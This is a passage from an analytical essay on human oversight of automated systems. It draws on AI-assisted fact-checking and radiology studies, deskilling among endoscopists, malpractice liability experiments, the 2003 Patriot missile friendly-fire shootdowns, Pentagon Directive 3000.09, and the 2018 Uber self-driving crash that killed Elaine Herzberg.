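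Agarwal and colleagues measured V(*x*) in an online experiment in which people checked facts with assessments from GPT-4o, and used it to predict the results of five arrangements. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's assessment. People did about equally well on those remaining cases without the assessment, so nearly all the benefit came from deciding who handled which case. Showing people the assessment was useful only when they had to decide every case, and then a three-level signal worked about as well as the exact probability.

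When the AI was confident, people put in less effort, as research on complacency predicts. But they also followed the AI too little, and would have been right more often if they had just accepted its answer. One person can do both, by barely looking into a statement because the AI seems sure and then trusting the little she found too much. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the under-response almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information. The participants gave the AI's assessments about the right weight. They needed to learn how often they themselves were wrong, so warning them that AI makes mistakes would have been the wrong remedy.

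This is consistent with the trials in which AI gave wrong advice, because someone can give an AI too little weight overall and still accept many of its errors.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than almost two thirds of them. The predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, because they helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated them as an independent opinion, although both opinions came from the same X-ray and could easily share the same mistake. Because of these errors and the extra time radiologists took when using the AI, most cases were best left either to the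 AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Patients' clinical histories, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses, which is a good reason to leave radiologists the cases where the AI is uncertain.

An automatic all-clear for the 30,464 mammograms that scored 1 to 7 would have matched the screening result in all but six cases. But a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall, so a hospital would have to weight the two errors differently, which the method allows. The hospital would also have to consider how else radiologists could use the time saved. A second reading of every mammogram that scored 8 or 9 would use about a fifth of the readings saved, and cancers are much more common in that group.

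Whatever the weights, someone would still have to ask women about symptoms. Among women who scored 1 to 9, radiologists recalled 114 because of symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump. And if no radiologist looked at a mammogram, the people who chose the cutoff would have to be responsible for a missed cancer. Lång and colleagues consider the law on AI reading alone unsettled, and see leaving the final decision to a radiologist as a practical way around this.

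As AI improves, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to keep human judgment. If GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in the fact-checking task, the best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of cases. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than automating everything. An organisation that kept people in such a task would need another reason, such as wanting somebody who can answer for the result.

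### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The rule for automating assumes that V(*x*) stays the same when the arrangement changes. This is plausible for an experiment, but over several years people may lose the skill that V(*x*) measures, as Bainbridge predicted. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

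AI that points out possible adenomas during the examination improves detection while it is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites two randomised trials in which the AI raised the adenoma detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well endoscopists detect adenomas without AI once they have used it routinely. They compared more than 1,400 unaided colonoscopies by experienced endoscopists in Poland, some from before AI was routinely introduced and some from several months after, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025). The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, gives a confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and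 sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never got AI, so it cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same months, such as heavier workloads or differences between patients beyond age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats such evidence as a signal that needs testing and does not establish how large or lasting the loss might be. That seems right, and a convincing test would introduce AI at a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals and track unaided detection rates at all of them.

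Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for a prompt, and been slow to readjust when working without one. Either way, some unaided practice did not prevent the problem, because the examinations that Budzyń and colleagues counted were themselves done without AI. A hospital that keeps a few AI-free sessions for practice should therefore also measure how well its staff do in them.

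Even with a loss of this size, AI would still benefit patients on average if endoscopists used it often enough. If AI raises the detection rate by nine points when it is on, and the rate falls by six points when it is off, the average rises as long as endoscopists use it in more than about 40% of examinations. These figures come from different countries and only illustrate the trade-off. But an endoscopist still has to answer for the examinations she does when the system is down, with less skill than she had before the hospital bought it.

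The MASAI trial provides indirect evidence on whether working with AI makes radiologists worse at working without it. Its 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before every session to decide which group to read for. If working with AI had weakened their unaided reading, results in the group without AI would have been worse and the trial would have overstated the benefit of AI. There is no obvious sign of this. Radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, about the same as the screening programme's usual rate. However, they did roughly half their sessions without AI, which few hospitals would continue after a trial.

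### What jurors make of a missed warning

A radiologist who keeps her skill may still have a reason not to use it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 ordinary people with two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem.

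The radiologist's defence suffered much more when the AI had found the abnormality she missed than it gained when the AI had missed it too. In the brain case, 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. This rose to 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed and fell to 50.0% when the AI had also missed it, though that fall could easily be chance. In the chest case, 2 Minute Medicine (2025), a medical news service, reports that 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with about 65% otherwise.

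Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient. Some learned its *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, 34.0% of these participants sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks that without this information, people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

The jurors' harsher verdict is partly defensible, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning had a reason to look again that an unaided colleague did not. But a jury sees only a case in which the warning was right. In MASAI, 13 out of every 14 women with the highest score had no cancer that screening could find, so a radiologist who cleared one of them was usually correct. Jurors can't know this if they hear only that the software gave a patient its highest score and that the radiologist sent her home.

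The order of work also affects how people judge liability. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group gave 282 people the same brain case, in which an AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without the AI and then with it, although both her readings were wrong. The experiment cannot show whether people gave her credit for an independent opinion or just for looking twice.

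Reading a short description is very different from sitting through a trial, with expert witnesses on both sides and other jurors to argue with. But *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, also suggests that American jurors are harder on doctors who reject AI advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that court-appointed experts determine liability in some countries, and the results may not apply there.

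### Changing the incentive to defer

When AI flags a scan that a radiologist thinks is normal, she can order more tests or trust her own judgment. If the tests find nothing, the patient has been through an unpleasant and expensive few days but probably won't sue. If she trusts her judgment and is wrong, she is worse off in court than if the hospital had never bought the AI. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's colleagues, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients and everyone who pays for healthcare bear the cost. The pressure is mainly to accept the AI's flags. If a radiologist sees something suspicious on a scan the AI has cleared, going along with the AI gives her no significant legal protection if they are both wrong.

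A hospital could have the software withhold its result until the radiologist has recorded her own. Like other forms of cognitive forcing, this would leave a record of her independent judgment, which she could show a court. The extra step takes time, as Bernstein acknowledges, and could use up some of the savings that justified buying the AI. The hospital could also record how often the AI's alarms and all-clears are wrong among its own patients, so that a court could judge a radiologist's decision to override the AI against those error rates.

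Another option is to delete the AI's results from the patient's file. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* tried to simulate this policy with a small group of radiologists. Deletion would remove evidence that jurors hold against radiologists, but it would also remove what an investigator needs to trace the mistake, and a patient whose doctor carelessly ignored a correct warning would never find out.

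Courts and legislators could require jurors to hear the relevant error rates, and could treat a recorded first reading as evidence of care. They could also change who pays damages. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% preferred that the radiologist and the manufacturer share it. Sharing liability makes sense when the software misses a cancer. But it would do little to reduce radiologists' incentive to defer to the software, because in the cases that jurors judge most harshly, the software was right and the manufacturer is not at fault.

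Making the hospital pay for mistakes would do more than making the radiologist pay. If the hospital bore the cost of both missed cancers and needless tests, it would want its radiologists to override the AI whenever that reduced the total harm. The hospital also chooses the software, the cutoff and the time allowed for each scan, so it has more power than the radiologist to prevent the next mistake.

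## Patriot missile crews in 2003 and the rules on human judgment in weapons

A radiologist who doubts the software can order another test, but the crew of an air-defence battery may have a minute to decide whether a symbol on a radar screen is a missile, and may die if they wait too long. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three people aboard them.

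Patriot's radar detects objects in the sky and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make, so the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

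That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception. Hawley thinks the war left the Army overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known dangers of leaving people to supervise automation and urged Patriot's developers and trainers to be cautious, but he "got nowhere".

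### A minute to identify a Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that the aircraft's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment should have answered automatically, but they got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

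The crew complied with the rules of engagement, which let the battery fire in self-defence against an anti-radiation missile. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, adds that the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement. The operator approved the engagement after accepting the system's classification.

The inquiry found that several safeguards had failed together. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit might not have displayed. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew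 could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats but not on false alarms. If the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### An order to get ready

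Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed the radar belonged to the enemy and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April this safeguard contributed to the second shootdown. CBS News reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was on a bombing run near Karbala.

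The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and create such "ghost tracks". Central Command, which ran the war, found that operators believed they were accurately detecting the same hostile missile, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If interference between their radars produced the track, agreement between batteries did not independently confirm that the missile was real.

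The tactical director at the battalion's command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile, but it did find the F/A-18. According to the news report on Central Command's findings, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. That account leaves out the misunderstanding Hawley describes. The difference matters for blame, because ordering an attack on bad information is a different mistake from not realising that you are ordering one.

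### Faults in the classifier and faults in the Army

The classifier misidentified the Tornado because the rules it followed were too broad. In the F/A-18's case, it reported an object that was not there. The IFF system, which should have protected friendly aircraft from mistakes like the first, had performed badly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, was "puzzled" that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

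But even a much better classifier would have needed sceptical operators. The board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection, and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. A classifier that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. How much a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on the number of friendly aircraft in the sky as well as on the software. In Iraq, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The board noted that largely automatic operation and trust in the software would suit a heavy missile attack, which the crews there did not face.

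Automation also had real benefits. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, almost certainly with success, and none caused damage or casualties.

Hawley's investigation began in 2004, when the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Like Bainbridge, Hawley concluded that relying on vigilance was unrealistic. He found that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. After 1991 it had even reduced the crews' experience and training. Soldiers learned drills by rote until they qualified for duty, then moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

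Hawley had warned the Army in 1992, so he was not a neutral observer. But the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board also reported that the Army had taught its operators to trust the system.

*Machine Failing* is more doubtful that experience would have helped, because even expert operators would have had very little time and information to overrule the classification. It puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. Under the usual "waterfall" process, contractors finish most of the design before the soldiers who will use it can test it, and by then changes are slow and expensive. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. Hawley makes the same complaint about the process, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis.

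Better training might have saved the Tornado, since a crew that had practised on false alarms could have waited for the flight path to change. Waiting would still have taken nerve, and would have been fatal if the missile had been real. The remedy for the F/A-18 was probably simpler. A console warning that "ready" now meant "fire" would have corrected the director's mistake in time.

### Nobody disciplined

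Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This seems right. The crew followed their training and rules. They had the authority to fire but could not identify the target, because they could not have known that the Tornado's IFF was faulty and had no wider air picture to check against.

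The tactical director's case is harder, because he ought to have known what his order would do. An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because he doubted the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The procedure that turned "ready" into an order to fire was also less than two weeks old. Central Command's spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

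Once the people at the consoles were cleared, nobody was left to answer for the deaths. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. He was right that there were several causes, but it doesn't follow that nobody was responsible. Testers knew about the misclassification, people who attended the exercises knew about the IFF, and Hawley had given his warning 11 years earlier. Whoever set the missile criteria and the rules of engagement had far longer than a minute to think about them. People had predicted these failures, but either they lacked the authority to correct them or nobody made them answer for leaving them uncorrected. The case therefore differs from the responsibility gap that Matthias feared, in which nobody could have predicted what the machine would do.

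Inquiries often focus on the last people to act. *Machine Failing* notes that the Pentagon's 153-page report on the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed the ship's combat system.

The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18's loss by forbidding Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came. The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen training substantially. Hawley reports that similar incidents still happen in tests of new software when events depart from the script. A US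 Navy ship made a similar mistake in December 2024, when it shot down one of the Navy's own jets over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine.

### Directive 3000.09

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the Pentagon's general policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A Patriot system in automatic mode fits this definition.

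The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not fix what is appropriate, and it does not demand that a person approve each attack. It does set requirements for three of the things that failed in 2003:

- *Interfaces* must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
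- *Testing* must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- *Training* must teach operators and commanders what the system can and cannot do.

The interface requirement is directly relevant to the order to bring launchers to ready. The testing requirement is less reassuring, because tests had already revealed Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for missiles, and testing protects people only if someone has the power to delay the weapon until the problem is fixed.

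The word "appropriate" could also turn out to be too weak. Air-defence systems had for years required "positive human control", a term Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. Developers and users claimed to meet this requirement even when it meant little more than having somebody at the console. The directive's more detailed requirements make such token compliance harder, but they depend on officials being willing to reject a weapon the armed forces want.

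The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that the new version still requires commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but no replacement appears to have been made public by early October, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

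A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite of the directive that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Among other things, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

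### A decision at each attack, or control through planning

People who want a human decision shortly before each attack argue that plans go out of date. Civilians may have moved into the area since the commander approved the target, and someone looking just before the attack might notice them. A late decision also gives investigators an identifiable person who judged that particular attack. Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems, adds that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake, whereas a fault in a fleet of autonomous weapons could make every weapon attack the wrong target at once.

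Others would put the control earlier, in the procedures commanders use to choose targets, weapons, areas and times. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, yet we don't usually say that the shell is out of human control. Planners may have hours to study maps and take legal advice, while an operator has a minute to decide from what is on a screen. Most of the causes that the RAF inquiry found, such as the missile criteria, the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route, were also decisions that people had made before that night. In a mass missile attack, operators may have no time to approve each engagement. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary in such an attack.

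A late human decision can add almost nothing. In the Tornado shootdown, the crew's approval relied on the same radar track and unanswered query that the software had used. A link to headquarters would have given the crew information the software lacked, and the RAF inquiry thought they would then have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. But planning can fail just as badly, as it did when the procedural safeguard of putting the launchers on standby misled the man who had to operate it.

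The dispute therefore depends on whether the person who decides last has time and information that the planners and the software did not have. If she does, a rule requiring her decision can save lives. Otherwise, it would be better to limit where the weapon may operate and what it may attack, and to take measures like the safe return corridors for aircraft that the Defense Science Board recommended. The tracking and tracing conditions allow for control either at the final decision or through these earlier measures.

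Software is also playing a larger part in planning. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If software proposes the targets, a commander at headquarters who approves the list may face the same difficulty as the Patriot crew, though with more time.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss these questions in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In September 2025, 42 states in this group issued a joint statement advocating "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Australia was not among them. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, and British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight".

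The phrases differ less in meaning than they seem to. British doctrine also promises "meaningful human control", but it proposes to achieve this through "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American wording. A treaty containing the 42 states' phrase would still have to settle how much time and information an operator needs, and which attacks a commander may authorise in advance.

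As of early October 2026 the talks had not produced a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The group's mandate is to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty there. States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere, but countries that object would be free to stay out.

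## The death of Elaine Herzberg and the test driver who was prosecuted

Shortly before ten on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but for most of the last six seconds before the crash she was looking down towards her phone. Unlike the Patriot crews, who could not have learned from their screens that the apparent missile was a Tornado aircraft, she only had to look at the road to see the danger.

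### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the collision from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car or Vasquez did |
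|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | – | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | – |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still | – |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, standing still | – |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | – |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, standing still | – |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | – |
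| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Car detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| About 1 | – | – | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Car sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the alert because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

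The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of somebody it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The car therefore failed the tracking condition, because its behaviour did not respond to the fact that a person was walking across the road, even though its sensors followed her for more than five seconds.

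Uber had not prepared its software for jaywalkers, although it knew to expect them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met jaywalkers, and its trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for them.

The braking rules left the most dangerous situations to the operator. If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms. During that second the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but nothing alerted her when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

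Removing the one-second pause probably would not have saved Herzberg. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. To save her, either the software or Vasquez had to recognise the danger earlier.

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Investigators who visited the road at night could see considerably more than the dashboard camera had recorded. Herzberg appears on the video only about two seconds before the impact, which seems to support Vasquez, but the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice her and start braking in time.

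### The safety driver's job

Vasquez had to watch the road and the automation with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Until autumn 2017, a second operator in the passenger seat took these notes. Uber then combined the two jobs, saying that a new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

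The NTSB thought a second operator could have spotted the hazard or reminded the driver of her duties. The reminder may matter more than having a second person watch the road, since Skitka found that pairs of students missed as many events as students working alone. With a colleague beside her, the driver probably would not have streamed a television show for 40 minutes.

Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. They checked so little video that they probably missed others. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who broke the ban, but it dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anybody had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash, and she had received a reward for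 her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. A supervisor watching almost any few minutes of the video would have seen the problem, but nothing in the car responded when an operator looked away.

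Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever Uber's own system was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give one system's commands priority over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, found on a test track that the car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

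Training was the strongest of the four arrangements. New operators took a course of at least three weeks, with classroom lessons, emergency exercises, written and driving tests, and a week on the road with a mentor. Vasquez had since driven the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB ruled out lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. The course taught her what to do in an emergency, but it could not keep her attention on the road. Uber let operators drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break, far longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective monitoring.

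Arizona's rules did nothing to correct this. Under an executive order issued on 1 March 2018, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that the cars met certain basic requirements. A company with a person in the car did not have to send anything, so Vasquez's presence exempted Uber from even this minimal duty, although the state did not require her to be able to do the job well. Federal guidance asked companies for a safety report but did not require one.

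### One prosecution

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by failing to assess safety risks adequately, oversee operators effectively, or take adequate measures against their complacency. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in that field. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

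The agency does not assign blame, so "probable cause" is not a finding that Vasquez was more culpable than Uber. In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He accused Vasquez of becoming complacent after 73 successful trips, and Uber of complacency in deciding that it no longer needed a second person because everything was going well.

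In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the test driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, which adds that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Under the plea, her offence could count as a misdemeanour rather than a felony if she completed her probation.

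### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology at the human's expense. A *moral crumple zone* forms when people misattribute responsibility for an outcome to somebody who had limited control over the system.

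One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators' instruments misled them about the cooling water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor and made the accident worse. Early news coverage blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish does not think people get the blame whenever an automated system fails. After a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time those accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones to form mostly right after highly publicised accidents.

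The Tempe crash fits this part of Elish's account well. Within days, television stations had repeatedly shown video of Vasquez looking down, and the city's police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault but that Vasquez might face charges. Elish also questioned whether the safety driver's role was appropriate, given how badly people take over from automation at short notice. She was writing before the NTSB's final report, when it still seemed possible that Vasquez had been looking at Uber's tablet, as she told investigators. The data later showed that Vasquez had not touched the tablet for about 19 minutes, and that her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

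This makes the case against Vasquez strong. She understood her one main duty and had trained for it, and she knew that Uber banned phones. Complacency can explain why somebody's mind wanders on a quiet road, but it is a much weaker excuse for starting a show before setting off and repeatedly looking at it. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to control the reactor with bad information, whereas Vasquez could have had all the information she needed by looking up. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to react instantly, but an attentive driver would have had seconds to save Herzberg's life. Herzberg was entitled to expect that attention from whoever sat behind the wheel.

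The case against Uber is also strong. The company gave people a task that decades of research had shown they do badly. It then removed the second operator, hardly ever checked the one who remained, turned off the factory braking and relied on that person to act in an emergency. With 254 operators in Tempe alone, some were almost certain to stop paying attention. Like the car company manager in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example, Uber's managers should have foreseen a crash of this kind, and they had months to think about it. Replacing Vasquez with a more conscientious person would have made the next death less likely, but keeping the factory braking on would have protected pedestrians from every operator's lapses.

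Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She had little control over the car's design, but she could have left her phone in her bag, so it was reasonable to blame her for watching it. If she had merely lost concentration after an hour of uneventful driving, the charge would have been much harder to defend, because nobody can stay vigilant for hours and people should not be held responsible for failing to do what they cannot do. Elish's concept applies better to how blame was distributed overall, because Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, even though her guilt did not make Uber's managers any less responsible.

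Several people at Uber were in a position to understand the risks and reduce them, so this was not a responsibility gap either. But it is much easier to prove that one person was watching television than to attribute a weak safety culture to particular managers. Prosecutors who look for an individual's negligence will therefore tend to focus on the operator, even when the company had more power to prevent the death.

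### Repairs after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, after making these changes:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The software ignored earlier positions and did not expect jaywalkers | It keeps an object's earlier positions and allows for people crossing anywhere |
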